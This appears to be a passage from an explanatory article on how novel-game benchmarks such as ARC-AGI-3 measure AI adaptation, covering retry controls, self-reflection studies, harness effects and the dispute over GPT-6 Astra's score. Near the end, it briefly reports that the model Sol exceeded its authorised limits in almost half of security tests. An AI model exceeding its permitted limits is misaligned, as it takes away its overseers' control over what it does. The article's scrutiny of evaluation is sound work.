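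They applied this method to two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, one trained on single games and the other on series of ten with a reward for the total score. If the single-game agent played all ten number games and earned 2.00 points in the last six, then by the researchers' measurements, having the series-trained agent play the first four games instead would raise this to 2.28. Having it play the last six instead would raise it to 2.59. The series-trained agent was better at both gathering evidence and using it, but its advantage in using evidence was larger at every hand-over point. In other games, the relative size of these advantages varied.

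Both agents played poorly, which limits what the split can show. Over ten number games, the series-trained agent averaged 5.78 points and the single-game agent 3.36. A simple program that halved the range and ignored the pattern would score about 8, so some of the series-trained agent's lead may come from better guessing rather than from recognising the pattern. The researchers did not publish hand-over results for Claude, GPT-4o or Gemini.

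Series training also helped somewhat on unfamiliar games. When Mittal and colleagues trained the small model on three types of game and tested it on a fourth, it scored 14% higher on average than the untrained model. Because this gain comes from changing the model itself, it is evidence that training can teach a model to learn across games, not that the model reviewed its own play.

### A second try without a review

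An improvement on the second attempt is weak evidence of learning by itself. A model that wins a level 30% of the time and learns nothing between attempts will still win at least once in six attempts 88% of the time. Testers therefore need a control group that gets the same number of attempts but does not review earlier ones.

Shinn and colleagues had such a group, and *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) is built around one. It gave three models up to six attempts at each of 640 small web tasks and 100 online shopping tasks, and every method continued from the same first attempt. Plain retries did well. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 157 of the small web tasks on its first attempt and solved 76 of them just by starting again. Reflexion beat plain retries in four of the six combinations of model and task set, and did worse in the two that used GLM-4.7-FlashX. Its largest gain was with GPT-5.4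 nano on the shopping tasks, from 39% to 55%.

The same researchers repeated the ALFWorld experiment with GPT-4o mini and sometimes hid the reviews from the player. After six attempts, the player had solved 76.1% of the tasks when it always saw its reviews, 74.6% when it never did, and 81.3% when the harness hid them a quarter of the time. When it always saw its reviews, the player solved 15 tasks that it missed without them, but it also missed 13 that it solved without them. A review can correct a mistake, but it can also keep the player committed to a wrong explanation when starting fresh would have worked better.

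Reviews may mainly help models solve problems in fewer attempts. In *DecompGym* (2026), where models design algorithms for large optimisation problems, models with reviews solved 963 problems within three attempts, while models without them needed ten. After ten attempts, the models with reviews had solved 970. Reviews helped most when the feedback identified the defect and least when it showed only that the result had missed its target. Losing a level in a game with hidden rules usually shows only that the attempt failed, so the large early gains may not carry over to such games.

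Smaller and older models gained even less. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports that small programming models tended to write nearly the same program again after seeing their first one. Written reviews reduced this repetition, but the smallest model still did 6.1 points worse than when it tried again without seeing its first program. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), 85% of second attempts after a review repeated the same type of error.

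Lin and colleagues did not run ten rounds without advice in OmniGameArena. Such a run would have shown directly how high the best score of ten rounds gets by luck.

### A review by another model, and a check on the diagnosis

If one model both plays and reviews, a tester can't tell whether a failure to improve comes from a bad diagnosis or from an inability to act on a good one. Giving the player a review by a stronger model would separate the two, but Lin and colleagues note that they have not tried this. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), a second copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes a review of up to five sentences, but in one of the experiments the player is also Claude Sonnet 4.6, so that experiment doesn't test a stronger reviewer either. OmniGameArena's published advice would make such a test simple, since a tester could give GPT-5.5's text to Claude Opus 4.7 and have it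 play the version of LastStand in which several tiles fall at once.

Testers should also check whether the diagnosis is true. The judge in OmniGameArena compared the advice with the reviewer's own list of causes, so a false cause could pass. In *RetroAgent* (2026), GPT-4o checked the lessons a model wrote about its attempts and found invented claims in 8.8% of the lessons from failures and 15.1% of those from successes. When the model could compare two attempts, the rates fell to 3.8% and 11.9%. A success may produce more false lessons because the model has no error to explain and has to guess which of its actions mattered. GPT-4o can also make mistakes. In a game, testers have a better method because they know the rules and can check the diagnosis against them.

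In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested whether agents use what they have stored from earlier tasks, such as web and household tasks. They tampered with the stored material of agents running on 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. When they replaced complete records of earlier attempts with irrelevant ones, success rates usually fell sharply. When they replaced short written lessons with irrelevant text or meaningless symbols, success rates hardly changed. In one set of web tasks, removing the lessons altogether lowered scores but corrupting them did not, so having a block of advice seems to have helped even when its content was useless.

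Many of those lessons were vague, which Zhao and colleagues name as one cause. The advice in LastStand was specific, and each model's results on the altered versions fit the advice it had written, so the content of the advice probably did affect play. Corrupting the advice would test this directly.

### What a model writes and how it plays

In one of LatentGym's number games, Gemini 2.5 Flash described a pattern in the targets but did not use it. The model had to guess a number between 365 and 10,365, but the targets always fell between 1,400 and 2,400. Before the tenth game, it wrote that the previous nine targets had ranged from 1,461 to 2,278. It then guessed 5,365, the middle of the full range, and needed 12 more turns. Searching only the narrow band would have saved about three guesses. A tester who saw only the model's comments would think it had learned the pattern, and could find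 out otherwise only by checking its guesses, which gave no sign that it had noticed the pattern at all.

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) found a similar gap in newer models, although its test is not a game. Each model had up to three attempts to steer a real Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre course of cones in a car park. After each failure, the researchers asked the model to reflect on what had gone wrong. GPT-6 Astra covered 49% of the course on its first attempt and finished it on the second. Claude Fable 5.1 covered 9%, 10% and then 45%. Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol described their mistakes accurately but drove much as before, and neither got past the first corner.

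Grok and Sol accurately described what went wrong, so diagnosis was not their main problem. Astra and Fable did improve, but the cause is uncertain. The models kept the whole conversation from one attempt to the next, so they may have learned from the record of the first drive without needing the review. Ramabadran and colleagues also ran only one series of attempts per model and had no comparison group that tried again without reflecting.

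A model can also improve its play but give a wrong reason for the change, or none. Testers therefore need evidence of both a correct diagnosis and a change in play that follows from it before they credit a model with self-reflection. None of the game experiments described here has tested this with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or later models.

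## What a game score can support as a capability claim

Most people who follow novel-game tests see a single percentage, without the experiments on exploration or self-reflection that could explain it. It is tempting to reason from "the model scores X on games it has not seen" to "the model can handle new situations". That argument needs four things to be true:

1. The score reflects the model's ability, and not mainly what the setup withheld or supplied.
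2. The games were new to the model and to its developer.
3. The model would do about as well on other new games.
4. Skill at new games carries over to unfamiliar situations outside games.

A score is weaker evidence for a capability claim the more likely that score would be if the claim were false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a model can adapt to new situations, and that a model with this ability would score above 90% nine times in ten. If a model without it would score that high only one time in ten, a high score raises the reader's estimate to about 79%. But if the developer could have trained the model on thousands of similar games, a model without the ability might score that high six times in ten, and the same score would raise the estimate to only about 39%.

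### When a low score understates a model

A low score shows that a model failed in one setup. Even repeated failures in that setup don't prove that the model cannot do the task, because one fair success in another setup would disprove it. For example, every frontier model had stalled on the paint-dipping game cd82 in ARC Prize's harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished it with OpenAI's two settings.

The right setup therefore depends on the claim. A company that plans to use a model with memory and code tools should look at scores obtained with both. A researcher studying how much a model can learn with little human help needs a minimal harness. A safety evaluator who wants to rule out an ability needs the strongest setup a skilled user could build, because a low score from a weak setup would be falsely reassuring.

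### When a high score overstates a model

Keeping the tasks secret doesn't fully protect a test whose format is public, because developers can train on similar tasks. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, could not measure exactly how much such training had raised scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

Games can also leak during testing, because a commercial model's provider receives every frame. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six reasoning settings in two harnesses, so OpenAI's systems handled up to 660 attempts at the 55 games. If records of those attempts entered the training data, OpenAI's next model would have seen the test. Chollet and colleagues describe leakage from ARC-AGI-2's semi-private tasks as a risk, not an observed event. Such a leak cannot explain Tufa Labs' score of 72.56%, because its system ran offline.

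Even if a model has never seen the games, its score may be due to features they share. ARC Prize itself describes the scope and format of ARC-AGI-3 as tightly bounded, with closed-ended goals. The table lists some of these features and what each one saves the player from having to do.

| Feature of the games | What the player never has to do | Situation without this feature |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Repeat a test to see whether the result was luck | Judging whether a medicine works |
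| Closed-ended | Decide when the job is finished | Planning a research project |
| One player | Predict someone who adapts or misleads | Negotiating a contract |
| Small grid | Decide which of many sources to consult | Starting a new job |
| Turn-based | Act before it is ready | Driving in traffic |

A test can use unseen games and still cover only one kind of game. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had language models write and repeatedly improve a search algorithm, then tested it in more than 400 environments, some of them held-out or computer-generated games. The algorithm consistently ranked near the top against 15 established versions of the same kind of search. But it had each game's rules and a program that calculates the result of any move, so its performance is good evidence of planning in unfamiliar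 games with known rules but doesn't show whether the system could discover rules.

*Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) argues that games should change their rules without warning. Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty that nobody can attach probabilities to, because nobody knows what might happen. This is a harder kind of novelty than that in ARC-AGI-3, which introduces new mechanics in later levels, so an experienced player knows roughly when to expect one.

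### How novelty runs out and what it costs to replace

AI systems have reached high scores on each new ARC-AGI test sooner than on the last. The best system reached 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 about five years after its 2019 release. ARC-AGI-2 came out in early 2025, and Alberto reports that GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on it in July 2026. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, and Astra reached 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness just over five months later. Better models probably explain much of this, but each new model also had more chance than the last to learn from published tasks, solutions and discussion. The scores alone don't show how much each factor contributed.

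Repeated testing makes games less novel even if they stay secret, because developers can use each score to judge whether their latest change helped. ARC Prize's 2025 competition received 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, or about ten per team. The organisers used one set of hidden tasks for the running leaderboard and another for the final ranking, so teams gained little in the final ranking by tuning their systems to the first set. Commercial developers face no such second test on ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize normally scores their models on the same semi-private games each time.

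At its published rates, ARC Prize paid testers about $43,000 for all their attempts at candidate games, assuming they finished the same share of these as of the public games. That is about $320 for each of the 135 games it kept. The full cost was higher, because this estimate leaves out the developers' salaries, the testing centre and the automatic checks.

Games written by language models are much cheaper. Verma and colleagues spent about $9 for each game they kept, not counting the cost of training the opponents, and Ying and colleagues needed about half an hour per game. But both methods mostly produce games of familiar kinds.

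New games in the same format only replace the puzzles, so models are still tested on a format that is no longer new. Scores on these games also can't be compared with earlier scores unless testers rerun older models on them, which can cost up to tens of thousands of dollars per run. Chollet and colleagues conclude that tests have to keep changing along with AI. ARC-AGI-3 was the first major format change in the series since 2019.

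### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026. At the news conference, its president, Greg Brockman, predicted that people would one day date the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to about that time, and added, "I think it might be about this model". AGI is a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him and several critics.

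ARC Prize disagreed on the day of the launch. It called Astra a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It noted that it had warned in the spring that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

At that time, ARC Prize had also presented the test as a way to warn of AGI's arrival, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Chollet said then that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI. The two positions are consistent only if the test is much better at ruling AGI out than at confirming it. A large gap between people and AI on easy games shows that AGI is not here. Closing the gap removes that reason for doubt but leaves any others. Chollet gave a stricter criterion in 2024, writing that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create tasks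 that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

Part of the dispute is over how to define AGI. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Fifty-five puzzle games cover very little of "any skill". OpenAI's definition concerns economically valuable work, for which a game score is only indirect evidence. An October 2026 EconoTimes article on Astra's two scores notes that OpenAI reported no result for the model on GDPval, a test of workplace tasks. Astra's 99.9% therefore can't settle whether the model is AGI under either definition.

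Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, argues that the harness mattered more than Astra's reasoning, because Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning set to "none" in the Provider Adapter harness and 62.7% at maximum reasoning in the Standard one. This is a good argument against quoting 99.9% without naming the harness, but her title goes too far. GPT-5.6 Sol also had preserved reasoning and compressed histories when it scored 38.3% on the easier public games. The harness alone evidently does not produce a score near 100%, so the model must account for much of the difference.

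Live Science calls the Provider Adapter harness proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers. This seems inconsistent with ARC Prize's description of it as one of its own two setups, documented in an open-source repository, and with Gemini 4 Argon's later score of 97.5% using it.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, objected to how OpenAI reported its results. OpenAI changed several figures after the launch. It cut Astra's published hallucination rate (how often the model states false information) from 4.2% to 2.0%, then changed it back to 4.2%. An early draft for journalists also gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which later became 99.9%. Reuel and Hardy attribute such changes to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests with small variations to find the highest score.

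For ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI may simply have switched from reporting one reasoning setting's score to another's, since ARC Prize found that Astra scored 98.6% at the maximum setting and 99.9% at "high". Picking the best of six settings raises a score slightly, but the lowest of the six was still 96.7%. The criticism therefore matters more for OpenAI's other figures, which ARC Prize did not check.

### Learning any game in human time

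Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University (NYU), and his colleagues propose a much more demanding standard. A general player would have to win any of the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without earlier training on them, in about the time a human player needs. *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, from NYU's Tandon engineering school, estimates that time at perhaps tens of hours for a skilled person. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes them as writing that researchers are "nowhere near solving" this challenge "and not even seriously attempting" it.

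They give a reason for doubting each main type of game-playing system:

- Programs that learn by trial and error need far more practice than people. Popular Science cites a curiosity-driven program that needed about four million key presses to finish a game, or 37 hours of continuous play, whereas people usually work out even new mechanics in under ten hours.
- Planning programs need a fast and accurate simulation of the game, which most modern video games don't provide.
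- Language models train mainly on text instead of sequences of play, and their successes in well-known games often depend on software built for those games.

Togelius and colleagues also write that a language model facing a game it has not seen will almost certainly fail. Astra's results show that this is no longer true of small turn-based puzzles. Results are mixed even on the benchmark by Li and colleagues, which Togelius co-wrote, where Gemini 3 Flash won 96% of its attempts at Escape and none at Boulderdash. The claim about popular games still holds, because those games can last for hours, run in real time and often leave the player to decide what is worth doing, and ARC-AGI-3 tests none of these things.

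Google DeepMind (2026) claims, based on its own assessment, that its agent SIMA 2 plays complex 3D games, including No Man's Sky and Valheim, in a human-like way. The claim doesn't show that the agent can learn an unfamiliar game unaided in the time a human would take, because SIMA 2 follows instructions in ordinary language and players have written a great deal about these games.

The proposed test would be hard to run. Popular games are well documented, so a language model has probably read about most of the top 100. Testers would need newly released games, and players post guides to those within days. The test would also be expensive. Astra's best run cost $342 per game, and ARC Prize's human testers took a median of about eight minutes to finish one. If cost grew in proportion to human playing time, a 20-hour game would cost about $50,000 and a hundred of them $5 million. This is a rough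 guess, but it may be why people try smaller versions first. The blogger vjeux, for example, offered $10,000 for an AI that could beat the Steam game Gambonanza without prior knowledge. He had finished it himself in about two hours.

### Whether game scores predict other abilities

If a game score measured a general ability to adapt, models with higher scores should also do better at long software projects, operating a computer and research. Comparisons between individual models give mixed evidence for this. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3, 7.8%, did not mean that it was weak at mathematics or programming. Alberto pointed out at the time that models of its generation were already refuting mathematical conjectures, and OpenAI said that Sol had carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, by itself.

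One explanation, from Togelius and colleagues, is that programming is a game with clear rules, definite goals and quick feedback, on which developers have trained models extensively. Chollet and colleagues similarly wrote in January 2026 that models can reliably automate tasks that their training data covers well and whose answers can be checked. On this view, Sol was good at programming because it was familiar, and ARC-AGI-3 measured something that programming tests leave out. If so, the game score is informative but predicts performance on familiar work poorly.

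The change from Sol to Astra is another test of whether game scores predict performance on other tasks. In the Standard harness, the ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. Live Science reports that OpenAI's own figures showed Astra 10% to 20% ahead of Sol on a range of specialised tests. Both models scored 61 on the general index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Astra also fell in the firm's ranking for workplace tasks and did worse than Sol on tests of customer service, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

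The flat index and OpenAI's results may both be right, because an average over many tests can stay flat while some of the individual scores rise. Live Science treats them as contradictory. But if adapting to new games had brought a general gain of similar size, the index should have moved. Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks that span several applications, in the same month that it scored 99.9% on the games.

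One result points the other way. Astra did far better than Sol in the driving test by Ramabadran and colleagues, which gave each model only one series of attempts. Driving by text commands was probably new to both models, so it is closer than an office task to what a novel-game score should predict.

A proper study would need many models and would have to allow for their age, since newer models tend to be better at almost everything. Suppose game scores and results on long software tasks have a correlation of 0.8 across 20 models, and each has a correlation of 0.85 with the release date. The correlation that remains after allowing for the date is

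(0.8 − 0.85 × 0.85) / (1 − 0.85²) ≈ 0.28

With 20 models, the 95% interval for that figure would run from about −0.2 to 0.65, which is too wide to show whether the game score added anything. Near-perfect scores make the problem worse, because if the leading models all score above 95%, their scores can't be used to predict differences between them.

It is also unclear whether any developer or evaluator relies on novel-game scores when deciding whether a model is safe to release. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC-AGI results in 2025 in their model cards, the documents that describe a new model, but these reports don't show whether the scores affected release decisions. Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange* describes a proposal to test how well AI systems adapt to and follow new game rules, as a step towards building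 safe models.

Safety depends on a model's ability and on whether it stays within the limits people set, which a model that learns quickly may or may not do. OpenAI reports that Sol went beyond its authorised limits in almost half of the cases in security tests, and Astra in none. Sol had by far the lower game score, so treating that score as a sign of low risk would have been a serious mistake.

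### What a careful report of a score should state

Testers can prevent many of these mistakes by publishing six facts with each score. The table applies them to Astra's 99.9%.

| Fact to state | Astra's 99.9% |
|---|---|
| Game set | 55 semi-private games, harder than the public ones |
| Setup | Provider Adapter harness at "high" reasoning, with no code tools in the harness; 54.8% in the Standard harness at the same setting |
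| Retries | The best of six reasoning settings, which scored from 96.7% to 99.9% |
| Cost | $18,817, or about $342 per game |
| Human baseline | Median number of actions among the people who finished each level |
| Developer's exposure to the format | Public since the 2025 preview; OpenAI had experimented with the public games before Astra's launch |

Even people who follow ARC-AGI-3 closely misread its human baseline. Alberto wrote that people reliably score above 90%, whereas OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. A report should explain the baseline plainly and give the average score of everyone who tried the games, including those who gave up, next to the baseline for finishers.

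A score report should include every run and describe any knowledge the system carried over from earlier attempts. The reported cost should include failed runs, since a system that succeeds once in five expensive attempts is less useful than its best result suggests.

Only developers can fully describe their exposure to the format. They should state whether they trained the model on the public games, generated games in the same format, or records of earlier semi-private tests, and how often they ran the public games while building it. A developer that doesn't know what its training data contains should say so, and readers should then treat the score as evidence only about games of this kind.
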